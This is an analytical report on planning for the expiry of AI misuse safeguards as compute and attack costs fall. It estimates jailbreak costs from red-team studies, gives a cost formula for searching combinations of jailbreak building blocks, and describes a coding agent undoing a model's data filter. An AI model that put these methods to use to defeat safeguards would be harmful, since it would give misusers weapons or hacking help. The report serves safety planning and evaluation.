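# Planning for the Expiry of AI Safeguards as Compute and Attack Costs Fall

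## What it means for an AI safeguard to expire

AI safeguards are technical measures and legal rules that developers and governments adopt to stop people from misusing an AI capability, or to make sure that somebody examines it. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, put hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, and withhold some of their strongest models from the public. Laws can place duties on anyone who trains a model above a certain size. Most of these measures make misuse expensive rather than impossible, and the expense tends to fall as chips get cheaper and methods improve, so a safeguard that works this year can stop working later even if nobody changes it.

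*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering by removing text about dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons, from a language model's training data. Filtering did not lower the model's scores on general tests, but the model did poorly on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge. When the researchers tried to teach it the missing material, the safeguard held through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If that retraining became a hundred times cheaper, the same money would buy 30 billion tokens, far more than the experiment tested, and the safeguard would probably fail, because a model can learn later what its developers left out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested filtering in downloadable AI models of proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but not necessarily durable against further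 training.

### Training, running and releasing a model

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

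Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker with access to the weights can use it to remove those refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. A single answer takes much less computing power than training, though models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer use considerably more than models that don't. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. "Compute" is a looser term for the chips and the work they do. Converting a FLOP count into money requires the price of chip time, which changes from year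 to year.

Developers also choose how to give people access. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch the traffic, block an answer, ban a customer, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run on private machines and modify, and the developer cannot recall it. Some arrangements fall in between, such as hosted models that customers may fine-tune through the developer's interface, and these give an attacker more options than a chat window does.

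### Attack cost and attacker budget

A safeguard's attack cost is the money, compute, data and skilled time needed to defeat it once by the least demanding known method. The attacker budget is the most that a given kind of attacker can spend on defeating it. A safeguard expires when its attack cost falls below the attacker budget. If *C*(*t*) is the attack cost at time *t* and *B* is the budget, the expiry date is the first *t* at which *C*(*t*) < *B*.

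Whether a safeguard has expired depends on the attacker, so we can't say whether it "still works" without specifying who is attacking it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 to defeat. It has already expired against a state intelligence service, but it still holds against an amateur with $1,000 to spend. If the cost falls a hundredfold, to $500, the safeguard has expired against the amateur too.

The attack cost is the cost of the cheapest known route to the capability. If breaking a model's defences costs $50,000 but an equally capable model without defences is free to download, the attack cost is close to zero, however well the defences did in testing.

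Legal thresholds need a slightly different definition, because a developer who trains a small model is not attacking anything. A rule that applies to models trained above a set number of FLOP expires when the models it covers are no longer the ones legislators wrote it for. This can happen when developers reach the same capability with less compute than the rule specifies.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

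Falling costs badly weaken some policies but barely affect others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains the difference by what a policy targets. A frontier target moves with the most advanced models. For example, a government that wants to know how fast the leading companies are moving can watch the few largest training runs each year. A fixed-capability target stays at one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a national power grid. That ability will be just as dangerous in five years as it is now, but far cheaper to build.

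Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper to reach. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute the best methods need for a given result. Performance as a function of investment is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). As both functions improve over time, the investment needed to reach a fixed performance falls, which the paper calls the access effect, and the performance a fixed investment buys rises, which it calls the performance effect. The same improvements that let a small group reach last year's abilities let a rich company move past them, so the big spenders can keep their lead.

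Frontier training keeps getting more expensive because the leading developers have chosen to spend more. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the price performance of AI chips took about two years to double. The best model of the year can cost more than its predecessor did, even as the predecessor becomes cheap to copy. The paper acknowledges that its equations leave out the need for data and capable engineers, and the possibility that companies keep their best methods secret.

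The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability can fall a long way. Training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, originally cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) posted figures from a project called nanochat, in which a model trained in about three hours for $73 scored higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. A regulator who wanted to supervise every GPT-2-level model would have had few developers to deal with in 2019, but would now have to supervise anyone with $73 to spend on training.

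*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes the same argument about larger models. Limits on an absolute level of capability would apply to a growing number of small actors, perhaps eventually private individuals, while limits on relative performance may stay workable. The paper cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020. Toner compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

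The same measure can work for a frontier target and fail for a fixed one. Toner points out that export controls on chips will not stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement. But the controls may well limit how many groups can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed for frontier training. Most misuse safeguards have fixed targets. For example, the knowledge that a filter keeps out of a model is still harmful after a better model comes along.

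### The adaptation buffer

A safeguard that will expire can still be valuable if people use the time before it does. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely and cheaply available. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment in advance.

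The British institute, AISI, takes a similar position in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which describes safeguards as a way to delay misuse, not to end it. Once a frontier model has a worrying ability, other developers can build that ability more cheaply each year, and it gets harder to ensure that all their models have good defences. Strong defences on the most capable and most widely used systems can still delay the point at which the ability becomes cheap and common.

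Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. People can start it earlier by forecasting and testing well enough to anticipate a capability, or end it later by temporarily delaying the capability's spread. Developers sometimes create a delay themselves. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up.

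*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) roughly calculates how long a buffer might last. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it takes about 12 years to fall to $1,000. That would be long enough to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or to rewrite liability law. But the calculation assumes that an attacker has to train the model from scratch, which is unnecessary if the attacker can download one.

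Some people argue that the buffer matters less than the lead, since defenders can use this year's best model against attacks made with last year's. Toner partly accepts this and treats it as one use of the buffer. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model cannot offset the advantage. Toner also acknowledges that the plan may fail, because the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together or the repairs turn out to be very hard.

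### Gradual lapse, sudden lapse and substitution

In the simplest case, a safeguard expires gradually as the inputs to an attack get cheaper. Those inputs include compute and skilled labour, and AI coding agents have begun to replace some of the labour. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a test on Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered out certain viruses. Using a coding agent, an AI engineer with no background in biology partly undid the filter's effect in a weekend for about $760, whereas an expert had earlier needed several weeks.

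The comparison is loose because the engineer could use training code that did not exist when the expert did the work, and the improvement on sequences held back for testing was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also think this model poses little danger, since better public models exist. They conclude more broadly that protections which assume "coding is hard" may work only for a limited time, and the $760 figure makes that easy to believe. A planner who tracks only the price of chips would miss this kind of decline.

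A safeguard lapses suddenly when somebody finds a new attack. One example is a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that makes a model answer most prohibited requests in a domain. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A discovery like this changes the cheapest known attack overnight, and nobody could have predicted its date from the trend in earlier attack costs. Toner raises the related possibility that a new technique abruptly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The safeguards on those models would be as strong as before, but they would be restricting access to a much greater hacking capability.

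A safeguard lapses by substitution when an unguarded model of equal ability appears and misusers switch to it instead of attacking the safeguard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, has the best measurements of how quickly this can happen. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

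The substitutes were also cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task at list prices, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that hosted models made in April 2026. Even so, a lag of months leaves much less time to plan than the 12 years in the training-cost calculation. Even if a developer maintains a hosted model's defences, another company can remove the protection they gave by releasing a comparable open-weight model.

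Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens the wait further. It lets them copy some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for the research that produced them. Bengio and colleagues note that this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the stronger model is closed.

### Safeguards that developers can and cannot renew

When an attack on a hosted model becomes known, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or close accounts that same week. Attacks can therefore become harder over time as well as easier. AISI needed about forty times as much expert effort to break one leading system as it had needed for another released six months earlier, though it did break both. Safeguards are renewed in this way only as long as the developer keeps paying for the work.

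Once a model's weights are openly released, the developer permanently loses the ability to update the safeguards on every copy. Monitoring, traffic filters and user bans all depend on controlling access, and anyone who holds the files can switch them off. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real obstacle for casual users, but determined people will have kept copies. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Any protection must therefore be in place at release and last for as long as the model's abilities remain dangerous.

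How long a safeguard lasts also depends on which resource attackers need to get past it, because some resources get cheaper faster than others. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. We can at least try to estimate how quickly cheaper compute will weaken a safeguard, but a safeguard that relies on attackers lacking data may last for years and then fail the day somebody publishes the data.

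The table applies both questions to five kinds of safeguard. One of these, unlearning, is further training that aims to remove knowledge a model already has. Watermarks are faint patterns in text, images or sound that a detector can recognise, and provenance records are notes attached to a file that describe how it was made.

| Safeguard | Scarce resource it relies on | Can anyone renew it after release? |
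| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute thresholds in AI law | The compute needed to train a model of concern | Yes, if lawmakers or regulators amend the rule |
| Unlearning and data filtering in open-weight models | Compute, data and skilled time for retraining | No; developers can only do better with the next model |
| Watermarks and provenance records | The skill and effort needed to remove or forge a mark without spoiling the content | Partly; a host can change the mark on new content, but not on files already in circulation |
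| Refusal training and misuse filters in hosted models | Skilled time to find a jailbreak that works | Yes, for as long as the developer maintains the service |
| Restricted release | The money, data and talent needed to build an equal model elsewhere | Partly; the developer can tighten access, but this stops helping once an equal open-weight model exists |

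## Measuring what it costs to defeat a safeguard today

To estimate when a safeguard will expire, a planner needs to know how much an attacker must spend to defeat it now. This requires listing the assumptions the safeguard depends on, deciding which attackers to plan for, and pricing the cheapest way past it.

### Writing the assumption as a testable sentence

Every safeguard that works by making misuse expensive depends on an attacker with budget *B* having to spend more than *C* on resource *R*, where *C* is a measured or estimated lower bound on the cost of the attack. The safeguard stops the attacker as long as *C* is at least as large as *B*.

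Developers seldom describe a safeguard's strength in terms of what it costs to defeat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that AI companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its previous version. That comparison can show that the safeguards have improved, but not that they are good enough.

FAR.AI's own technical report contains a claim of this kind. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, write that the safeguards on the two strongest models they tested have proven "much more robust than those of their earlier predecessors". That may well be true, but it doesn't mention an attacker or a price, so it's hard to say what would prove it wrong. The measurements in the same report support a more exact claim:

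In July 2026, an attacker with $10,000 who tried jailbreaks at random from FAR.AI's pool needed, on average, more than $14,000 in Claude Fable 5 query fees to find one that worked on at least three quarters of the test requests about chemical threats.

The budget *B* is $10,000, the floor *C* is $14,000 and the resource *R* is paid queries. Repeatedly finding such a jailbreak for $5,000 by the same method would refute the sentence.

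The sentence also includes a date, a model version and a subject, because attack costs vary with all three. FAR.AI's expert had found ten jailbreaks that worked across biology requests on Grok 4.3, a model from SpaceXAI. None worked that broadly on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the new version had about as many weaknesses as the old one, or more, in the other four subjects, so Grok's safeguards had improved only for biology.

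### Choosing attacker budgets

Published figures for *B* are easier to defend and compare than ones a planner makes up. The research organisation RAND has five, called operational capacity levels, which it drew up in 2024 for a report on protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them for the theft of research secrets.

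| Level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
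| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 experienced people, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion |

These levels need some adjustment for misuse. RAND's budgets cover a whole operation against an AI company. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon also has to pay for materials and equipment, so only part of the money is available for defeating the safeguard. RAND also describes the lower-level attackers by their skill in information security, which a would-be poisoner may not have. I would treat the dollar figures as upper limits on what each type of attacker could spend on defeating a safeguard.

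Money is also a poor measure of what some attackers can do. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal group, but a disgruntled employee may have a great deal of access and very little money. States at OC4 and above can use legal cover and intercepted communications, which have no market price.

The gaps between levels are wide. A safeguard that costs $20,000 to defeat and one that costs $900,000 both hold against OC2 and fail against OC3. The first will expire against OC2 much sooner, because the cost of defeating it only has to halve, so the attack cost is worth recording as well as the level.

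### Pricing the cheapest route

A planner should price each known route to the capability that the safeguard blocks, such as jailbreaking a hosted model or fine-tuning an open-weight one, and use the lowest figure. The price of attacking a hosted model includes compute, data, skilled time, and the cost of getting accounts and replacing any that the developer bans.

Published prices often leave out some costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which calculates the cost of running AI agents on hacking and cyber defence tasks, counts model fees and paid lookups but not servers, storage or analysts' time reviewing the results. Skilled time can easily be the largest cost. An attack that needs $60 of queries and 40 hours from someone who could earn $100 an hour costs $4,060.

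Most attempts fail, so the price of an attempt is not the price of a success. *TRACE* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, derives the conversion. Suppose testers make *N* attempts at an average cost of *b*, and a fraction *p* succeed. They spend *Nb* and get *Np* successes, so each success costs *Nb*/*Np*. The number of attempts cancels out:

expected cost = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = *b*/*p*

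If an attempt costs $2 and 4% of attempts succeed, a success costs $50 on average. One-off costs, such as writing software or collecting data, are extra.

The formula helps interpret published success rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons requests in November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would therefore need an average of about 18 attempts per success on Gemini 4 Neon and 71 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attempt costs the same on both models, GPT-6.2 Astra is about four times as expensive to break.

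A success rate can still hide large differences in effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the standard measure for counting a jailbreak that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole query allowance. The paper's alternative gives slower successes a lower score, but with the settings it uses, every success scores between 0.8 and 1, so attacks that need very different numbers of queries still get similar scores. For expiry planning, it's better to divide actual spending by the number of successes.

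The expected cost is an average, so some attackers will succeed for less. If each attempt has the same independent chance of working, an attacker who can afford the expected cost succeeds about 63% of the time, and one with a tenth of that money succeeds about 10% of the time. When hundreds of people are trying, some are likely to succeed before the average cost falls to each attacker's budget, so a planner who waits until then will act too late.

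### When every attempt fails

If no attack succeeds during testing, the formula divides by zero, but the failures still limit how high the success rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

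With no successes in 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. A success would therefore take more than about 333 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $40, the expected cost is more than about $13,300.

This floor depends on how hard the testers tried. If they make 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 and still find nothing, the floor rises tenfold even though the model hasn't changed, so a low floor may mean only that the testers stopped early.

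The floor also covers only the attacks they tried, because the calculation treats the 1,000 attempts as random draws from a pool, and attacks outside that pool could not be drawn. In tests by the network equipment company Cisco (2026), the success rate of single-message attacks was a poor guide to that of attacks spread over a conversation. The two rates differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and which rate was higher varied by model.

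### FAR.AI's July 2026 test

FAR.AI applied these ideas to four hosted models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

The targets were 360 harmful requests, split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical information that outside experts had judged hard to pass off as innocent. The other half were less technical but plainly malicious.

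Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them in three stages, separately for each model and subject:

1. Each combination faced eight requests and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the subject. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

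An automated system scored the answers. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 600, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the reported one.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's 500 combinations also failed against those two models, but 385 were universal in at least one subject for Grok and 231 were for Gemini.

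These prices follow the simple formula of cost per combination divided by success rate. Sixty-three successes at $58 each imply that the team spent about $3,650 on Grok, or $3.65 per combination, with a 6.3% success rate. Gemini cost about $5 per combination, and only 1.8% succeeded.

When the team asked Grok 4.5 each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, it gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of them, including seven about radiological and nuclear threats. Someone who needs only one answer, rather than a method that works on most questions, may pay far less than $58.

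FAR.AI used the same pool of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these types reliably produces usable help in the five subjects. Other developers already use all the defences it calls for. Timm and colleagues treat a failure as proof that a model's security is behind the state of the art, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the model is secure. The standard doesn't include an attacker budget, so planners can't derive an expiry date from it. FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks change, so a pass under version 1.0 will also go out of date.

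### The cost model behind the prices

The $58 figure is an average over all 63 jailbreaks, but a real attacker can stop after finding one. Near-duplicates also distort the average. If all 63 were variations on one idea, the first would cost more than $58 to find. An appendix to the report therefore models an attacker who tries the combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one.

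This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, with a pass mark of 75%. The team chose 103 because it is the smallest sample that accepts a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% at least four times in five, while accepting one with a rate of only 75% no more than one time in twenty. The expected cost is

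*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *D*

where *c* is the average price of a query and *s* is the average chance that a combination survives the first test. The bracket is therefore the expected number of queries spent on each combination. *V* is the number of combinations, and *W* is the sum of their individual chances of passing both tests, so *V*/*W* is the number that the attacker expects to try. *D* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful combinations are all different and grows as they share more building blocks.

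If nothing succeeds, *W* is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. The team then sets *W* to about 3, following the rule of three, and reports the result as a lower bound. The table compares the headline averages with the model's estimates for individual subjects. For Grok and Gemini, it omits biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak.

| Model | Average cost per jailbreak found | Attacker who uses the short test first | Attacker who runs the long test on everything |
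| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The floor of $14,200 is the same for both strong models, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show which of them is harder to break. The rule of three puts a lower bound only on the average cost. A lucky attacker could therefore spend much less than the floor, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence.

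The team also varied the settings one at a time. The length of the short test mattered most. Grok's median price across the five subjects ranged from $122 with a three-request test to $925 with none, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. Demanding more certainty in the long test raised every model's price roughly in proportion. Raising the 75% bar lowered prices because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer queries. The order of the models by price never changed.

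Estimating an expiry date requires actual dollar figures, while a leaderboard needs only a stable order. Gemini's median attack cost is below RAND's $1,000 amateur budget with every version of the short test that the team tried, and well above it without one. The lower figures are the right ones to use because attack cost means the cost of the cheapest known route. By those figures, the safeguards on both Grok and Gemini had already expired against amateurs, at least outside biology and for those with FAR.AI's software.

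### Toolkits, experts and adaptive attacks

The prices assume that the attacker already has a toolkit that stores the building blocks, combines them and scores the answers, which few amateurs do. Timm and colleagues accept that for anyone else the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices. The one-off cost of building the toolkit has to be added to the formula, and it could be far more than $58. Attackers could avoid that cost as soon as somebody published a similar toolkit, and most of what is needed to build one is already public.

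Expertise makes a universal jailbreak cheaper to find. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with the same knowledge would expect to try one or two instead of sixteen. The headline prices cover only random search and exclude an expert's time. The team also did not check whether the answers were accurate. If many were wrong, a useful jailbreak would cost more than the headline prices, though the report cites recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their abilities.

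The most serious omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI left them out because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive methods work particularly well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. AISI announced one such method, an automated technique, in February 2026.

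The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their floor of $14,200 stays just above RAND's $10,000 budget for a lone professional only if that professional never learns from a refusal. It provides almost no information about an OC3 group, which has ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million.

Fable 5's recent history is another reason for caution. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak, a month after someone had beaten the safeguard.

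An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also use another model. For most of the five subjects, that model was Grok 4.5, at $58 or less, provided its answers were good enough. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and the cheapest route on the price list cost more than $14,000. But the list omits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of it to produce the sample harmful answers it needed for its scoring guides.

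## Estimating how fast the cost falls

FAR.AI's figure of $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is a July 2026 price, and a planner needs to know what the same attack will cost later. The planner can estimate this by working out how quickly each input to an attack is getting cheaper and combining the rates, or by measuring how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones.

The first method splits the attack cost into parts:

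*C*(*t*) = *X* ÷ (*H* × *A*)^*t* + *W*(*t*) + *D*(*t*)

Here *X* is today's price for the attack's compute, and *t* is the number of years from now. *H* is the factor by which the number of operations a dollar buys grows each year, and *A* is the factor by which better methods reduce the operations needed. *W* is the price of skilled labour, and *D* covers all other costs, such as data and replacement accounts.

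### Compute per dollar

Hardware has the slowest of the measured rates. The two-year doubling time that Pilz and colleagues cite for the price performance of AI chips makes *H* about 1.4. The data are old; Heim and Pilz date them to between 2006 and 2021 in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Using less precise numbers improved chips by up to another factor of ten, but designers can repeat that gain only a few times because precision can only be reduced so far.

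An attacker's cost also depends on demand for chips. According to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Rental prices can stay flat or rise while chips improve, so a current quote from a cloud company is better evidence of that cost than the two-year rule.

### Algorithmic efficiency

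Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, explains how researchers estimate *A*. If last year's methods took 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of capability and this year's take 10^23, efficiency has improved tenfold. To measure this, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and capability score. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy too quickly to compare models across many years.

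One approach, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute fell. Another is to fit a statistical model, an assumed equation linking compute, time and capability, to all the data at once. The essay compares studies by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and Scher (2025). The table gives their main results, with Ho's own best guess in the last row.

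| Study | Method | Improvement per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Both | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Both | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines on a graph | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will keep the ability to restrain AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. The 60 comes from Scher's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, then averaged the slopes using subjective weights. The average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a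 year, or a factor of about 58, but the median was only 16.

If the first model in a comparison used compute wastefully, the estimate of progress will be too high. In the LessWrong comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high figure on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for poor methods. The critic overstated the problem, since dropping two data points still left an average of about 44× per year. But the median is safer, because one wasteful model barely changes it. Ho gives an absurd example of the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which works out to an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

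The low estimates also have faults. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, so it misses what developers have since learned about training models to reason. Ho's statistical work also assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The estimate is too low if the companies with the best methods also buy the most compute, because some of the methods' effect is then attributed to compute, and too high if those companies buy the least. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated.

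Scher's study is about how fast others can cheaply reach a level that somebody has already reached. This is closer than frontier progress to what a misuse safeguard faces, which is a reason to take the median of 16 seriously. But the existing dollar records show slower declines, even though they include cheaper hardware as well as better methods. The first two rows below come from Pilz and colleagues, and the third uses the nanochat figures Willison posted.

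| Model trained | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | About 3.8 times |
| Language model at GPT-3's level | $4.6 million in 2020 | About a tenth of that in 2022 | About 3.2 times |
| Language model at GPT-2's level | $43,000 in 2019 | $73 in 2026 | About 2.5 times |

If *A* were 10 and *H* were 1.4, these costs would have fallen by a factor of 14 each year. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and all three models are small by current standards, which may be part of the explanation.

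### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers at MIT FutureTech tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining models at different sizes with older and newer methods. Ho reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

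Most of the other innovations they tested gave the same small benefit at every size. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the team's own summary, puts their combined benefit at less than a factor of ten, and under 10% of the total improvement. Most of the gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead researchers. If they keep measuring against the same old method with ever larger training runs, the gap widens every year, and they could mistake the growing benefit of one good idea for a steady supply of new ones.

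The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the team extrapolated the results five orders of magnitude, to 10^23. Ho considers the question open, and better data could also explain much of the progress. But if the finding holds, a single figure for *A* is wrong for most attacks. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model to undo a data filter uses very little compute and would benefit much less from this progress than a company training a new frontier model. I would use a factor of 2 or 3 per year for the fine-tuning attack and around 10 for building an equal model from scratch, though none of these studies measured fine-tuning attacks directly.

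### The price of running a model

Many attackers pay for a model's answers or an AI agent's work without training anything themselves, so the price that matters to them is the price of inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combined current and historical prices to find the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

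Cheaper hardware, better methods and competition between sellers all contributed to the fall in cost. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open models, which removes some of the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the figure from *The Price of Progress* with an Epoch AI estimate and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. However, Epoch AI measured the compute used to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running one. There is no reason to expect the two to fall at the same speed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

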